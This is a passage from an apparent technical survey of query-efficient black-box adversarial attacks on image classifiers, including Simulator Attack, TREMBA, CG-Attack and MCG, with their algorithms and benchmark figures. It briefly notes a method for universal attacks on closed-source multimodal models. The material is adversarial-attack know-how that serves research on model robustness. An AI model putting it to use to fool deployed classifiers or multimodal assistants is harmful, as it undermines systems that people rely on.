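and the image then moves by a fixed amount per pixel value, in the direction of the sign of $g_i$.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested a version with tiling, which gives neighbouring pixels a shared value in $g$ and so leaves fewer numbers to estimate. On Inception-v3 with an L-infinity budget, the running estimate alone lowered the failure rate to 11.6%. This was about 60% of the drop from NES to Bandits, and tiling accounted for the rest. On the images that NES could also fool, the mean fell from 1,735 queries to 1,214 with the running estimate and to 703 with both. Tiling contributed even more under an L2 budget, where the corresponding means were 2,938, 2,421 and 999. Ma and colleagues' pseudocode draws $u$ at full image size, without tiling, and they list no tile size for their Bandits baseline. Their images are at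 most 64×64 pixels, so omitting tiling probably matters less for their attack than it would for one on ImageNet photographs.

### Training on recorded attacks

The Simulator is a ResNet-34, an ordinary classifier architecture, but its training data is unusual. Ma and colleagues ran the Bandits attack against networks they had trained themselves and recorded every query along with the logits that the attacked network returned. They used fourteen networks for the two CIFAR datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 classes) and sixteen for Tiny ImageNet.

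Each task comes from the attack on one image and one network, and consists of 100 consecutive query pairs from a random stretch of that attack. The first 50 pairs serve for adaptation and the last 50 for testing. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw 30 tasks.
2. For each task, copy the Simulator's current weights into a temporary network and take 12 gradient steps on the first 50 pairs. This is the inner update.
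3. Run the adapted copy on the last 50 pairs and measure how far its logits are from the recorded ones.
4. Differentiate that error with respect to the weights before adaptation, add up the results over the 30 tasks, and change the Simulator's weights accordingly. This is the outer update.

Training makes three passes over 30,000 tasks, which contain six million recorded images in total. The resulting 3,000 outer updates took 72 hours on one Nvidia V100 processor. Training does not involve the target, and one Simulator per dataset is used for all undefended targets on that dataset.

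Both updates use the same loss, squared error on the logits. With $\hat p$ for the Simulator's logits, $p$ for the recorded ones and $n$ for the number of pairs,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\|\hat p_{i,1}-p_{i,1}\|^2+\|\hat p_{i,2}-p_{i,2}\|^2\Big),$$

where the second index picks out the two images in a pair.

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A student learns more from scores than from labels, because the label "cat" doesn't show whether dog came second or by how much. An attacker needs that information because the margin loss is the gap between the top two classes. The Simulator has a different teacher in each task and must approximate its outputs within a dozen gradient steps, whereas a student in ordinary distillation has one teacher and plenty of training time.

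### Why nearly identical queries are hard to imitate

The two images in a query pair hardly differ. When $g$ has length 1, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are about 0.57 apart, so after multiplying by $\delta = 0.01$, the images are only 0.0057 apart in L2 distance. Spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, that is about 0.0001 per pixel value, or a fortieth of one step in an 8-bit image. The attack therefore assumes that the target accepts unrounded pixel values. A classifier can be highly accurate on photographs and still be useless for telling which of two such images has the lower loss.

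The Bandits update depends only on the difference between the two losses, so an error that shifts both equally has no effect. Suppose the target's margins are 1.800 and 1.795. A simulator that returns 2.300 and 2.296 is off by about half a unit each time, but its difference has the right sign and nearly the right size, so $g$ moves in the correct direction. A simulator that returns 1.798 and 1.799 is within 0.004 both times, but it moves $g$ in the wrong direction. Squared error on logits is much lower for the second simulator. Ma and colleagues' loss is therefore a proxy for how well a simulator guides the attack, and a simulator with a lower error does not necessarily guide it better.

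Recorded attacks help with this difficulty because they contain the kind of images that the Simulator will be given. Unlike Meta Attack's network, the Simulator trains on long sequences of altered images, each barely different from the last, and is penalised for failing to reproduce the small changes in a network's logits from one image to the next.

Training and attack match less closely than Ma and colleagues suggest when they call the two stages seamlessly connected. The Simulator adapts to 50 pairs in training but only ten in the attack. The recorded queries used for training also come from attacks in which a real network supplied every score. In Simulator Attack, the Simulator supplies the scores for most steps, and its mistakes can lead to images that no recorded attack would have reached.

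### The attack on a new target

The attack on each image begins with a ten-iteration warm-up, in which the attacker sends both images of every pair to the target, as in Bandits, and stores them with their logits. The Simulator then takes ten gradient steps on the stored pairs.

From then on, the attack queries the target in only one of every $m$ iterations, with $m = 5$ by default. In the other four, the Simulator supplies the logits, and the Bandits update uses them as if they had come from the target. The attack adds each pair it sends to the target to the store, then trains the Simulator for another three to five gradient steps. The store holds ten pairs and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. After iteration 60, its contents span about the last fifty iterations, so the Simulator's fit gradually shifts from the target's outputs on the original image to its outputs on the altered one.

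In 100 iterations with the default settings, the attacker queries the target in each of the first ten iterations and then in every fifth one from 15 to 100, which makes 28 iterations. At two queries each, that is 56 queries, compared with 200 for Bandits. The attacker also needs to know when the target has misclassified the image, but this need not take extra queries. The images in each pair are so close to the current one that the target's scores for them show whether the current image is misclassified, at worst a few iterations late.

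Over a very long attack, the warm-up has little effect on the ratio, which approaches $m$, a fivefold reduction in queries to the target. This best case assumes that the Simulator's scores are as good as the target's.

### Why the measured saving is smaller

Ma and colleagues attacked 1,000 images per dataset, with an L2 budget of 4.6 or an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Against WRN-28, a wide 28-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, untargeted Bandits attacks under the L2 budget averaged 107 queries, or about 54 iterations. If its simulator imitated the target perfectly, Simulator Attack would need about 37 queries for the same 54 iterations, but it averaged 48 in the experiment.

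The gap between Simulator Attack and perfect imitation is far wider under the L-infinity budget. On PyramidNet-272, Bandits averaged 1,015 queries and Simulator Attack averaged 779. Perfect imitation would reduce the Bandits average to about 220.

The attack saved fewer queries than expected because it needed more iterations. With one iteration in five querying the target, at two queries each, 48 queries correspond to roughly 80 iterations on WRN-28, against 54 for Bandits. On PyramidNet-272, 779 queries correspond to some 1,900 iterations, against about 508. When the Simulator wrongly predicts which image of a pair has the lower loss, $g$ moves in the wrong direction, and later iterations have to correct the error. Simulated iterations use no queries themselves, but these errors lead to more iterations that do. The conversions are rough because they start from averages, but the difference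 between the two cases is too large to be an artefact.

One plausible reason for the difference is the large L2 budget. A change with an L2 norm of 4.6 can alter every pixel value of a CIFAR image by 21 of the 255 steps, while the L-infinity budget allows only eight, for an L2 norm of at most 1.7. With the larger budget, almost any downhill direction soon leads to a wrong label, so an inaccurate Simulator is good enough. Hard images under a tight budget need a more accurate direction for longer.

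Fewer queries do not necessarily mean less computation, because the attacker has to fine-tune a ResNet-34 repeatedly for each image. *An Optimized Black-Box Adversarial Simulator Attack Based on Meta-Learning* reports that, on a single graphics card, a variant of the attack took about 10 hours for an untargeted experiment on four target models and about 72 hours for a targeted one.

### Results on undefended targets

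The CIFAR targets also include GDAS, a small network whose architecture came from an automated search, and WRN-40, a deeper version of WRN-28. Each cell shows the results for Bandits and then Simulator Attack.

| Untargeted attack | PyramidNet-272 | GDAS | WRN-28 | WRN-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2: mean queries | 151 → 92 | 66 → 34 | 107 → 48 | 98 → 51 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity: mean queries | 1,015 → 779 | 391 → 248 | 611 → 466 | 542 → 419 |
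| CIFAR-10, L-infinity: success rate | 99.6% → 96.5% | 100% → 99.9% | 99.4% → 98.1% | 99.9% → 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100, L2: mean queries | 58 → 29 | 54 → 29 | 64 → 33 | 65 → 34 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity: mean queries | 266 → 129 | 209 → 124 | 262 → 196 | 260 → 209 |

Both attacks succeeded on every image under the L2 budget and on at least 99.8% of the CIFAR-100 images under the L-infinity budget, so their query counts are directly comparable in those settings. Simulator Attack used between 20% and a little over 50% fewer queries than the other attack.

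On CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity budget, Simulator Attack has a lower success rate than Bandits on all four targets. The average query counts leave out failed attacks. If each failure is counted as the full 10,000 queries, Simulator Attack's saving over Bandits shrinks to 3% on the two wide networks and disappears on PyramidNet-272, where Simulator Attack averages about 1,100 queries and Bandits about 1,050. The saving remains large only on GDAS, at about a third.

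On Tiny ImageNet, the Simulator's untargeted attacks under the L-infinity budget on three larger networks (DenseNet-121 and two versions of ResNeXt-101) used 13% to 21% fewer queries than Bandits and succeeded slightly more often, for example on 96.8% of images instead of 94.1%. In targeted attacks under the L2 budget, the Simulator raised success on the two ResNeXt targets from about 72% to about 84% and cut the mean from about 3,550 queries to about 2,520. NES still had the highest success rate on both, at 88%, but it needed almost twice as many queries. In targeted attacks, NES starts from a picture of the chosen class and works back towards the original image, so its high success rate is weak evidence of the quality of its gradient estimates.

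A flawed simulator can raise the success rate, probably because it allows more iterations within the query limit. With 10,000 queries, Bandits can run for 5,000 iterations, and Simulator Attack with $m = 5$ can run for nearly 25,000. On an image that needs many small steps, the extra iterations can more than make up for many poorly directed ones.

Simulator Attack does much better than Meta Attack in all of these tests. On WRN-28 under the L2 budget, Meta Attack averaged 1,853 queries, about 39 times as many as Simulator Attack, with 98.6% success. Ma and colleagues trained both on the same networks and ran Meta Attack with 125 coordinates per round of finite differences, instead of the 500 that Du and colleagues used for colour images.

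The size of that lead depends on how well Meta Attack is set up. Its success rate on PyramidNet-272 under the L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 was 33.8% in Ma and colleagues' early draft and 90.6% in the published version. The figures for Bandits and Simulator Attack are the same in both.

In the draft's abstract, Ma and colleagues put the average saving over Bandits at about a factor of two. In the published paper's abstract and conclusion, they claim a reduction by "several orders of magnitude" compared with the baseline, which they define as Bandits, but the results do not support this. Mean queries fall by at most a factor of 2.2 on undefended targets, on WRN-28, and by no more than a factor of 2.4 on defended ones. Ma and colleagues themselves describe the saving as up to twofold when discussing the results on undefended targets. A tenfold reduction on WRN-28 would leave about 11 queries,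 fewer than the 20 needed for the warm-up alone. The gap to Meta Attack is larger but still less than two orders of magnitude.

### How often to query the target

Ma and colleagues varied the interval $m$, the length of the warm-up and the size of the store while attacking WRN-28 on CIFAR-10 under the L2 budget. A longer interval hardly affected untargeted attacks but lowered the success rate of targeted ones. They attribute this to the Simulator having fewer opportunities to learn to imitate the target, which matters more when the attack is difficult.

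For targeted attacks, they therefore report results with $m = 3$ as well as $m = 5$. 100 iterations take 80 queries with $m = 3$ and 56 with $m = 5$. Each cell below gives the success rate and the mean number of queries.

| Targeted attack | Bandits | Simulator Attack, m = 3 | Simulator Attack, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, PyramidNet-272 | 99.7%, 852 | 99.1%, 896 | 97.6%, 815 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, WRN-40 | 98.4%, 997 | 95.6%, 980 | 94.0%, 793 |
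| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, PyramidNet-272 | 84.5%, 2,830 | 80.9%, 2,655 | 78.7%, 2,474 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, WRN-28 | 76.9%, 2,037 | 83.1%, 1,855 | 80.8%, 1,676 |
| CIFAR-100, L2, PyramidNet-272 | 99.6%, 1,442 | 99.3%, 921 | 97.8%, 829 |
| CIFAR-100, L2, WRN-40 | 91.5%, 2,436 | 92.6%, 1,552 | 83.9%, 1,211 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, PyramidNet-272 | 81.2%, 3,222 | 89.4%, 2,732 | 83.7%, 2,410 |

In all sixteen comparisons, which cover two datasets, two budgets and four targets, an interval of $m = 3$ gives more successes than $m = 5$ but a higher mean query count. Simulator Attack succeeds less often than Bandits in six of the sixteen with $m = 3$ and in eleven with $m = 5$.

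The longer interval often appears to need fewer queries only because it fails on the images that require many. On WRN-40 with CIFAR-100 and the L2 budget, counting failures as 10,000 queries gives averages of about 3,080 for Bandits, 2,180 for $m = 3$ and 2,630 for $m = 5$, so an attacker who cares about difficult images would choose $m = 3$. There is little reason to use the Simulator for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 under the L2 budget, because the three averages against GDAS are 718, 718 and 715.

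Longer warm-ups raised the average number of queries, largely because every warm-up iteration takes two queries. With a warm-up of 50 iterations, the first 100 iterations would take 120 queries, and with a warm-up of 100 they would be plain Bandits. If a longer warm-up had made the Simulator much more accurate, the attack could have made up for the extra queries later, but evidently it did not. The size of the store made no clear difference.

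### Copying one target or preparing for many

An older way to imitate a target is to train a network from scratch on the target's outputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls this substitute model training and describes its aim as a functionally equivalent copy of the whole target. The attacker collects or generates images, has the target label them, trains the substitute on the labeled images, and then uses it for a transfer attack.

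Substitute training needs many queries to each target at the start, but few for each further image. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, it therefore compares badly with gradient estimation for a few images and better as the number grows. Simulator Attack needs no initial queries to the target, because its training uses other networks, but it must query the target for every image it attacks. At 48 queries each, 1,000 images take 48,000 queries, which would be enough to have the target score nearly all of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and give a substitute a very good start. The Simulator's advantage is greatest for someone who wants to alter a handful of images on each of many targets.

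Moraffah, Sheth and Liu (2022), in *Exploring the Target Distribution for Surrogate-Based Black-Box Attacks*, criticise substitutes for matching the target only on the inputs used to train them. This is less of a drawback for the Simulator, which has to be accurate only near one image and only for the few iterations before the target returns new scores.

Simulator Attack makes strangely little use of the network it has trained. The attacker holds the Simulator's weights and could compute its exact gradient by backpropagation, but the attack instead feeds it pairs of images and estimates one slope at a time, as if it were a black box. This keeps the queries in the form the Simulator was trained on, and it may help if the network's outputs are more reliable than its gradients. However, each simulated iteration gets very little information from the network.

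### Later simulators

Simulator Attack appears to have only one direct successor. In 2022, *An Optimized Black-Box Adversarial Simulator Attack Based on Meta-Learning* introduced Simulator Attack+, which keeps the Simulator and its training but changes the attack in three ways.

The first change uses the Simulator's internal features. Visualisations for nine images showed that, even before fine-tuning, the Simulator responds to much the same image regions as the target, although its class probabilities are quite different. Simulator Attack+ perturbs those regions more strongly, in a direction that is a weighted average of the current direction and earlier ones. It adds this extra perturbation only after an iteration that queried the target, because a Simulator without enough fine-tuning might give the wrong direction.

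The second change is that Simulator Attack+ queries the target often at the start, because the first simulated scores can misdirect the attack, and then lets the interval between queries grow to a maximum. The third change, for targeted attacks, groups images by their features in the Simulator and starts the attack on each image from the perturbation already found for the centre of its group. Images that this does not help go back to the ordinary starting point.

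In untargeted attacks, the gains are negligible. On CIFAR-10 under the L2 budget, the averages are 93, 32, 48 and 50 queries, compared with 92, 34, 48 and 51 for the original. In targeted attacks, both the number of queries and the success rate drop sharply. On PyramidNet-272 with CIFAR-100 and the L-infinity budget, for instance, the mean falls from 2,410 queries to 1,606, and the success rate falls from 83.7% to 70.8%. Raising the query limit from 10,000 to 20,000 brings the success rate back to 84.0% but increases the mean to 2,150. With success rates roughly matched, the reductions in queries relative to the original are mostly between 3% and 12%, and on one target the original needs slightly fewer queries. This comparison is uneven because the original attack still had to stop at 10,000 queries.

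The tests of individual changes are hard to reconcile with the result of combining them. On CIFAR-100 under the L-infinity budget, the push on important regions alone cut the mean on WRN-28 from 196 queries to 133 at its best setting, while the complete Simulator Attack+ averaged 188 on the same target. Nine settings of the growing interval, tested on one target, gave means from 808 to 866 queries, against 829 for the fixed interval, and none improved the median. Querying the target more often at the start did little to solve early misdirection, though that may well be a real problem.

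Other recent work on imitation has returned to one target at a time. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) uses meta-learning to stabilize an attack on a single target. Its attack, MetaDFME, has no real images, so a generator produces synthetic ones for the target to label and a substitute to learn from. The generator changes its images as the substitute improves, which can make the substitute's accuracy rise and fall. Meta-learning gives the generator a stable set of shared features from which it adapts to the current substitute. The meta-learning tasks are successive stages of one attack, and the generator is not trained on other targets.

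*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses a simpler method to keep query counts low. The attacker first trains a substitute on synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The attacker then has the target label an equal number of these images from each class, using one query per image, and trains the substitute on those labels. Like the Simulator, this substitute does most of its learning before the attacker queries the target, but it learns to recognise the classes rather than to adjust quickly to an unfamiliar classifier.

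Meta-learned attacks have also changed in what they adapt. Yin and colleagues adapt a generator of perturbations, while Fu and colleagues start with a learned perturbation and estimate gradients only if it fails. Neither method has to predict the target's scores, so neither depends on getting tiny differences between those scores right.

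## Generating perturbations from the input image

A query attack normally starts from the unaltered image and uses its early queries to find which direction to perturb it. An attacker with surrogate models can instead start from a perturbation that already fools them, and use queries only to correct it. The starting perturbation may be one fixed pattern for all images, or a network may generate a different one for each image.

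### One pattern for every image

The fixed pattern comes from research on attackers who know the target's weights. Yuan, Chen and Yu (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a single pattern that fools a classifier on most images after one gradient step on each. Earlier work had looked for universal perturbations, which have to fool the classifier without any such step. Yuan and colleagues applied MAML to the pattern $v$ instead of a network's weights. Write $L$ for the classifier's cross-entropy loss, which rises as its predictions get worse, and $B$ and $B'$ for two batches of images. Then

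$$v' = v + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_v L(B+v)\big), \qquad v \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(v + \beta\,\nabla_v L(B'+v')\big).$$

The derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so this is first-order MAML in effect.

Yuan and colleagues trained the starting pattern on 100 CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. One gradient step from the unaltered image cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on the test images to 41.4%, and the same step from the learned pattern cut it to 20.3%. Patterns learned on six other networks did nearly as well, cutting the ResNet-18's accuracy to between 21% and 25%. However, the gradient step always used the target's own gradient, so only the starting pattern had to transfer. They did not try the same step from a random pattern, which might also have helped.

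A black-box attacker has to estimate that gradient. Fu and colleagues learn the pattern on four surrogates, add it to the image and send the result to the target. If the target's label is not yet the chosen one, they estimate the gradient from 14 random directions, which takes 15 queries including the one at the current image, and then update the image:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \gamma\,\text{sign}(\hat g) + \eta\,(x_i - x_{i-1}).$$

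The last term is momentum. With $\eta$ set to 0.01, it adds only 1% of the previous move and can hardly explain any gain.

In their main test, the attacks had to make the classifier label 900 CIFAR-10 images as frogs, using at most 600 queries per image, or about 40 iterations. The test included the random control, which starts from a random pattern of the same size. Each table cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries. P-RGF biases random directions towards a surrogate's gradient.

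| Target | No starting pattern | Random pattern | Learned pattern | P-RGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 85.1%, 271 | 88.4%, 240 | 96.3%, 130 | 82.0%, 137 |
| VGG16 | 87.1%, 272 | 89.3%, 250 | 97.1%, 108 | 87.2%, 121 |
| GoogLeNet | 97.1%, 243 | 98.2%, 221 | 99.0%, 149 | 98.9%, 129 |
| ResNet-18 | 98.3%, 203 | 98.7%, 185 | 99.7%, 81 | 99.0%, 107 |
| ResNet-34 | 94.0%, 234 | 95.7%, 197 | 98.3%, 108 | 96.9%, 134 |

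A random pattern saves 18 to 36 queries, and the learned one saves another 73 to 141, so the training clearly matters. However, the changes to the images are large, with an average L2 distortion of about 3, compared with 0.77 for Meta Attack's targeted CIFAR-10 images, if both use pixel values between 0 and 1.

In a second test, Fu and colleagues trained the pattern only on animal photographs and used it to make classifiers label images of other vehicles as trucks. It still gave the highest success rate on every target, but its lead over the random pattern shrank to between 35 and 72 queries, and P-RGF needed fewer queries on three of the five targets. The test is also easier than it sounds, because the surrogates had learned to recognise all ten classes, including trucks.

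Meta-learning probably contributes little to these results. The inner and outer updates have the same step size, so the inner update is a lookahead of only about one ordinary training step. A universal perturbation trained on the same surrogates might be as good a starting point, but Fu and colleagues did not try one.

The idea has since spread beyond classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) uses Reptile to learn a starting pattern for attacks on closed-source multimodal models, which take both images and text. Each task is a different outcome the attacker wants, rather than a batch of images. The stated reason for learning a starting pattern is that one trained from scratch on a few images tends to pick up shortcuts that work only for those images or that outcome.

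### What the image adds

Unlike a fixed pattern, which can exploit only what images have in common, a network that takes the image as input can adapt the perturbation to each image. It can follow the edges in a particular photograph, or push one picture towards the class "dog" and another towards "deer".

Meta Attack's network also takes the image as input, but it predicts a gradient, which gives only the direction of the next small step. A perturbation generator produces a complete change that can use the whole perturbation budget, so the attack can succeed with a single query. The generator's task is also easier to learn, because it needs to find only one of the many perturbations that fool the classifier, whereas a gradient predictor has to match the image's one gradient on that classifier.

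If the first perturbation fails, the attacker needs a way to use the target model's output. TREMBA does this by searching the inputs to part of its generator, and CG-Attack does it by adjusting a probability distribution over perturbations. Both attacks were developed without meta-learning.

### TREMBA's search over a short code

TREMBA comes from Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*. An encoder $E$ compresses the image into a short code $w = E(x)$, and a decoder $D$ expands the code into a perturbation:

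$$v = \epsilon\tanh\big(D(w)\big).$$

The tanh function keeps every entry between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so the perturbation always stays within the L-infinity budget. Huang and Zhang trained both parts to fool surrogates, using a form of the margin loss that keeps falling until the wrong class's logit leads by 200. This trains the generator to push images beyond the surrogate's decision boundary, and they chose the large margin because it helps perturbations transfer.

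The attack first decodes the image's own code and tries the result. If that fails, it uses NES to search over the code rather than the pixels, with 20 samples per step. For a 224×224 photograph, the code has 1,568 numbers and the image has 150,528. The formula for NES with 20 random directions gives an expected cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients of about 0.11 in code space and 0.01 in pixel space.

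Searching a smaller space is not enough by itself to make an attack effective. AutoZOOM also searches a compressed space, but its decoder learned to reconstruct photographs. In attacks meant to make classifiers label ImageNet photographs as a tench, a kind of fish, AutoZOOM succeeded on 26% to 32% of images, while plain NES on the pixels succeeded on 94% to 98%. Huang and Zhang also shrank AutoZOOM's code to 512 numbers for untargeted attacks, which made it perform worse. TREMBA's code works because its decoder turns most codes into harmful perturbations. In the tench attacks, these perturbations contained patterns that looked like fish scales.

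With a limit of 50,000 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.031, TREMBA's attacks targeting the tench class succeeded on 96% to 99% of images and averaged 853 to 1,210 queries, compared with 10,276 to 14,418 for NES. Unlike most averages in this literature, these count queries for failed images. TREMBA's main drawback is that it needs a separate generator for every target class.

### CG-Attack's partly transferred distribution

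CG-Attack, from Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, learns which perturbations are likely to work on an image rather than a single best one. On a surrogate, Feng and colleagues define the distribution they want by giving each perturbation $v$ within the budget a probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\lambda\,\ell(x+v)\big),$$

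where $\ell$ is the margin loss. Perturbations that come closer to fooling the surrogate are more probable, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. They then train a flow to approximate this distribution. A flow is a network that reshapes Gaussian noise into samples from a more complicated distribution and can also run backwards, from sample to noise. Training needs only random perturbations and their losses, which spares the attacker from running a full attack on every training image.

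The distribution for the target will differ from the one for the surrogates, since the networks may differ in architecture and training images. Feng and colleagues call these differences surrogate bias. To correct for them, they keep the flow's weights fixed and refit the noise. The weights determine what kinds of pattern the flow can produce, and the mean and spread of the noise determine which it produces most often. They refit the noise with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that samples a batch of perturbations, queries the target with each, and shifts the noise towards the samples with the lowest loss.

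On CIFAR-10, untargeted CG-Attack averaged between 30 and 82 queries on four target networks, with a median of one query on each and success on at least 99.9% of images. For each target, the other three networks served as surrogates.

### The Meta Conditional Generator's flow

The Meta Conditional Generator (MCG) also uses a flow, but adds meta-training so that the attacker can adapt the flow to each new image before the first query on an altered version of it. MCG can use CG-Attack as its final stage, and the two papers share several co-authors.

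Let $u$ be the Gaussian noise and $v$ the perturbation that the flow makes from it for image $x$. The flow has $M$ layers, all invertible. Running it backwards takes the perturbation $r_0 = v$ through intermediate results $r_1, r_2, \dots$ to the noise $r_M = u$, and the probability density of the perturbation follows from the change-of-variables rule:

$$\log p(v \mid x) = \log p(u) + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \log\left|\det \frac{\partial r_i}{\partial r_{i-1}}\right| .$$

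The determinants correct for stretching. If a layer spreads the noise over a wider range, the density at each point has to fall in proportion.

Suppose an image has a single pixel value, and the flow computes $v = 0.01 + 0.005u$ for it, where $u$ is standard normal noise and $v$ is the perturbation. A perturbation of 0.02 comes from $u = 2$, where the noise has density 0.054. The flow squeezes the noise by a factor of 200, so the perturbation has density 0.054 × 200 = 10.8. A perturbation of 0.01 comes from $u = 0$ and has density 79.8, about seven times as high. For another image, the flow might compute a different centre and width.

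A general determinant would take far too long to compute with thousands of coordinates. The flow avoids this with layers that shift and scale half of the numbers by amounts computed from the other half and from the image. That other half stays the same, so the layer is easy to undo, and its determinant is the product of the scales. Yin and colleagues use three blocks of eight such steps. For ImageNet, they also restrict the generator to low spatial frequencies, an eighth of the original resolution in each direction, which leaves 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528.

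The flow helps but is not essential. In Yin and colleagues' tests on the four CIFAR-10 targets, the combination with Square Attack averaged 30 to 58 queries with the flow, 33 to 98 with a recurrent generator in its place, and 39 to 121 with a convolutional one.

### Training one image at a time

Yin and colleagues begin with ordinary pre-training. They run 50-step projected gradient descent on a surrogate model for a large set of images, then train the flow for ten epochs to assign high likelihood to the resulting perturbations. The flow learns to imitate the output of another attack, without any check at this stage on whether its own samples fool a classifier.

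Meta-training adds that check. Each image is a task, and one surrogate supplies all the gradients: a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. A round goes as follows:

1. Draw 16 images and give each its own copy of the generator.
2. For each image, sample a perturbation from its copy, add it to the image, and compute the margin loss on the surrogate. Backpropagate through the surrogate into the copy and update it with Adam. Do this four times, with a new sample each time.
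3. Move the shared weights towards the average of the 16 adapted copies, which is the Reptile update. With an outer rate of 0.0006, they go 0.06% of the way.

Treating a single image as a task is unusual, because a task normally has some examples for adapting and others for testing. Here the generator adapts to one image and only has to attack that image. Meta-training is therefore a search for weights from which four gradient steps are enough to specialise in almost any image. The attacker later takes the same kind of steps on each new image, so in this respect training closely resembles the real attack.

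The loss that Yin and colleagues define is zero once the surrogate mislabels the image, so it gives the generator no training signal to move the image further past the surrogate's decision boundary. TREMBA's loss does not have this weakness.

### From old answers to a new guess

During the attack, the surrogate passes information from the target to the generator. For each new image, Yin and colleagues go through three stages:

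1. **Update the surrogate.** Take images from earlier attacks, both original and altered, along with the scores the target returned for them. Fine-tune the last three layers of the surrogate so that its scores come closer to the target's. For the image now under attack, only the target's scores on the unaltered version are available.
2. **Update the generator.** Take a few gradient steps on the new image, as in meta-training, with the updated surrogate.
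3. **Query the target.** Sample a perturbation and hand it to an existing attack as its starting point. Store the scores that come back for use on later images.

With $g$ for the surrogate's predictions and $f$ for the target's, the loss in the first stage for an earlier image is

$$\text{CE}\big(g(x+v),\,f(x+v)\big) + \text{CE}\big(g(x),\,f(x)\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy.

Simulator Attack also fine-tunes a network on the target model's outputs, but it starts over for each image and needs 20 warm-up queries each time. MCG uses outputs the attacker has already collected from attacks on earlier images. An attacker who wants to alter only one image has no earlier outputs, so there is little data for fine-tuning the surrogate.

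The third stage can use many attacks. A random-search method starts from one sampled perturbation. NES and CG-Attack, which draw samples themselves, can use the whole distribution. Yin and colleagues tested six attacks this way, including Meta Attack and Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that lower the loss.

### Closed-set results

In a closed-set test, the surrogate and the target are trained on the same images and classes, which favours any method that relies on a surrogate. Yin and colleagues also tested the generator on other datasets, on a commercial tagging service and on defended models, but the closed-set tests cover the widest range of attacks. They used L-infinity budgets of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ten ImageNet classes, with a limit of 10,000 queries.

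Square Attack usually gave the best results. Each cell below shows Square Attack's mean number of queries, first without the generator and then with it. Success rates were all at least 99%, so the averages are comparable.

| Dataset and target | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-PreAct-110 | 227.3 → 39.7 | 504.7 → 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 260.3 → 47.6 | 624.8 → 133.1 |
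| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 342.0 → 57.9 | 827.2 → 141.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-110 | 165.5 → 29.6 | 400.1 → 55.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 72.8 → 31.7 | 1,097.7 → 797.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 82.6 → 24.8 | 1,112.7 → 784.4 |
| ImageNet, WRN-50 | 136.1 → 59.9 | 1,678.7 → 1,148.9 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 210.8 → 123.8 | 1,789.0 → 1,455.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the generator cuts the mean number of queries by a factor of about five or more in nearly every case. In untargeted attacks, the median is one query for all six attacks on all four target models, so the first guess worked on at least half of the successfully attacked images. The mean can still be 40 because the remaining images can take many more queries. The count evidently excludes the query that obtains the target model's scores for the unaltered image.

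For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues report that the first guess worked on 60.1% of images for ResNet-18, 71.3% for VGG-16, 51.3% for WRN-50 and 30.0% for Inception-v3. Calculating from these figures and the means with Square Attack, the remaining images took an average of about 78, 84, 122 and 176 queries, close to what Square Attack needs for an average image without a generator. Most of the saving therefore comes from images on which the first guess works. Starting from that guess may still help with the others, which are probably harder than average. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that images far from the target's decision boundary need more queries with all kinds of query attack.

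Targeted attacks on ImageNet gain much less from the generator. Square Attack needs 19% to 32% fewer queries, but its median is still between 519 and 868, so the first guess rarely works. With NES, the mean number of queries falls by only 4% to 5%, although success rises by two to seven percentage points. With CG-Attack, the mean changes by at most 3%. Transfer to one chosen class is especially hard when there are 1,000 classes. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the generator's guesses come much closer to succeeding, and Square Attack needs a median of only 17 to 33 queries.

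### More surrogates or a better-trained generator

Yin and colleagues compare MCG with the earlier generators using a single surrogate for each method. This isolates the effect of the method, but it disadvantages the earlier generators because their developers used several surrogates.

CG-Attack needed far fewer queries with three surrogates than with one. With three, Feng and colleagues reported a mean of 81.6 queries on a ResNet-PreAct-110 and 30.1 on a PyramidNet-110. With one, Yin and colleagues measured 230.0 and 93.7 on the same architectures. Adding MCG reduced these to 112.3 and 74.1, still more than CG-Attack needed with three surrogates and no meta-training.

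TREMBA's results differ even more. At a budget of 0.05 on ImageNet, Huang and Zhang trained it on four networks and reported means of 8 to 27 queries for untargeted attacks. Yin and colleagues trained it on one network and reported means of 160 to 1,232. The two papers attacked different targets, and two of Huang and Zhang's were deeper networks from the same families as their surrogates. But TREMBA also needed only 19 and 8 queries on their other two targets, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, which were not. The best MCG combination on ImageNet averaged 19 to 92 queries, depending on the target. An attacker who can download several pretrained classifiers may gain as much from using them all as from meta-training a generator on one.

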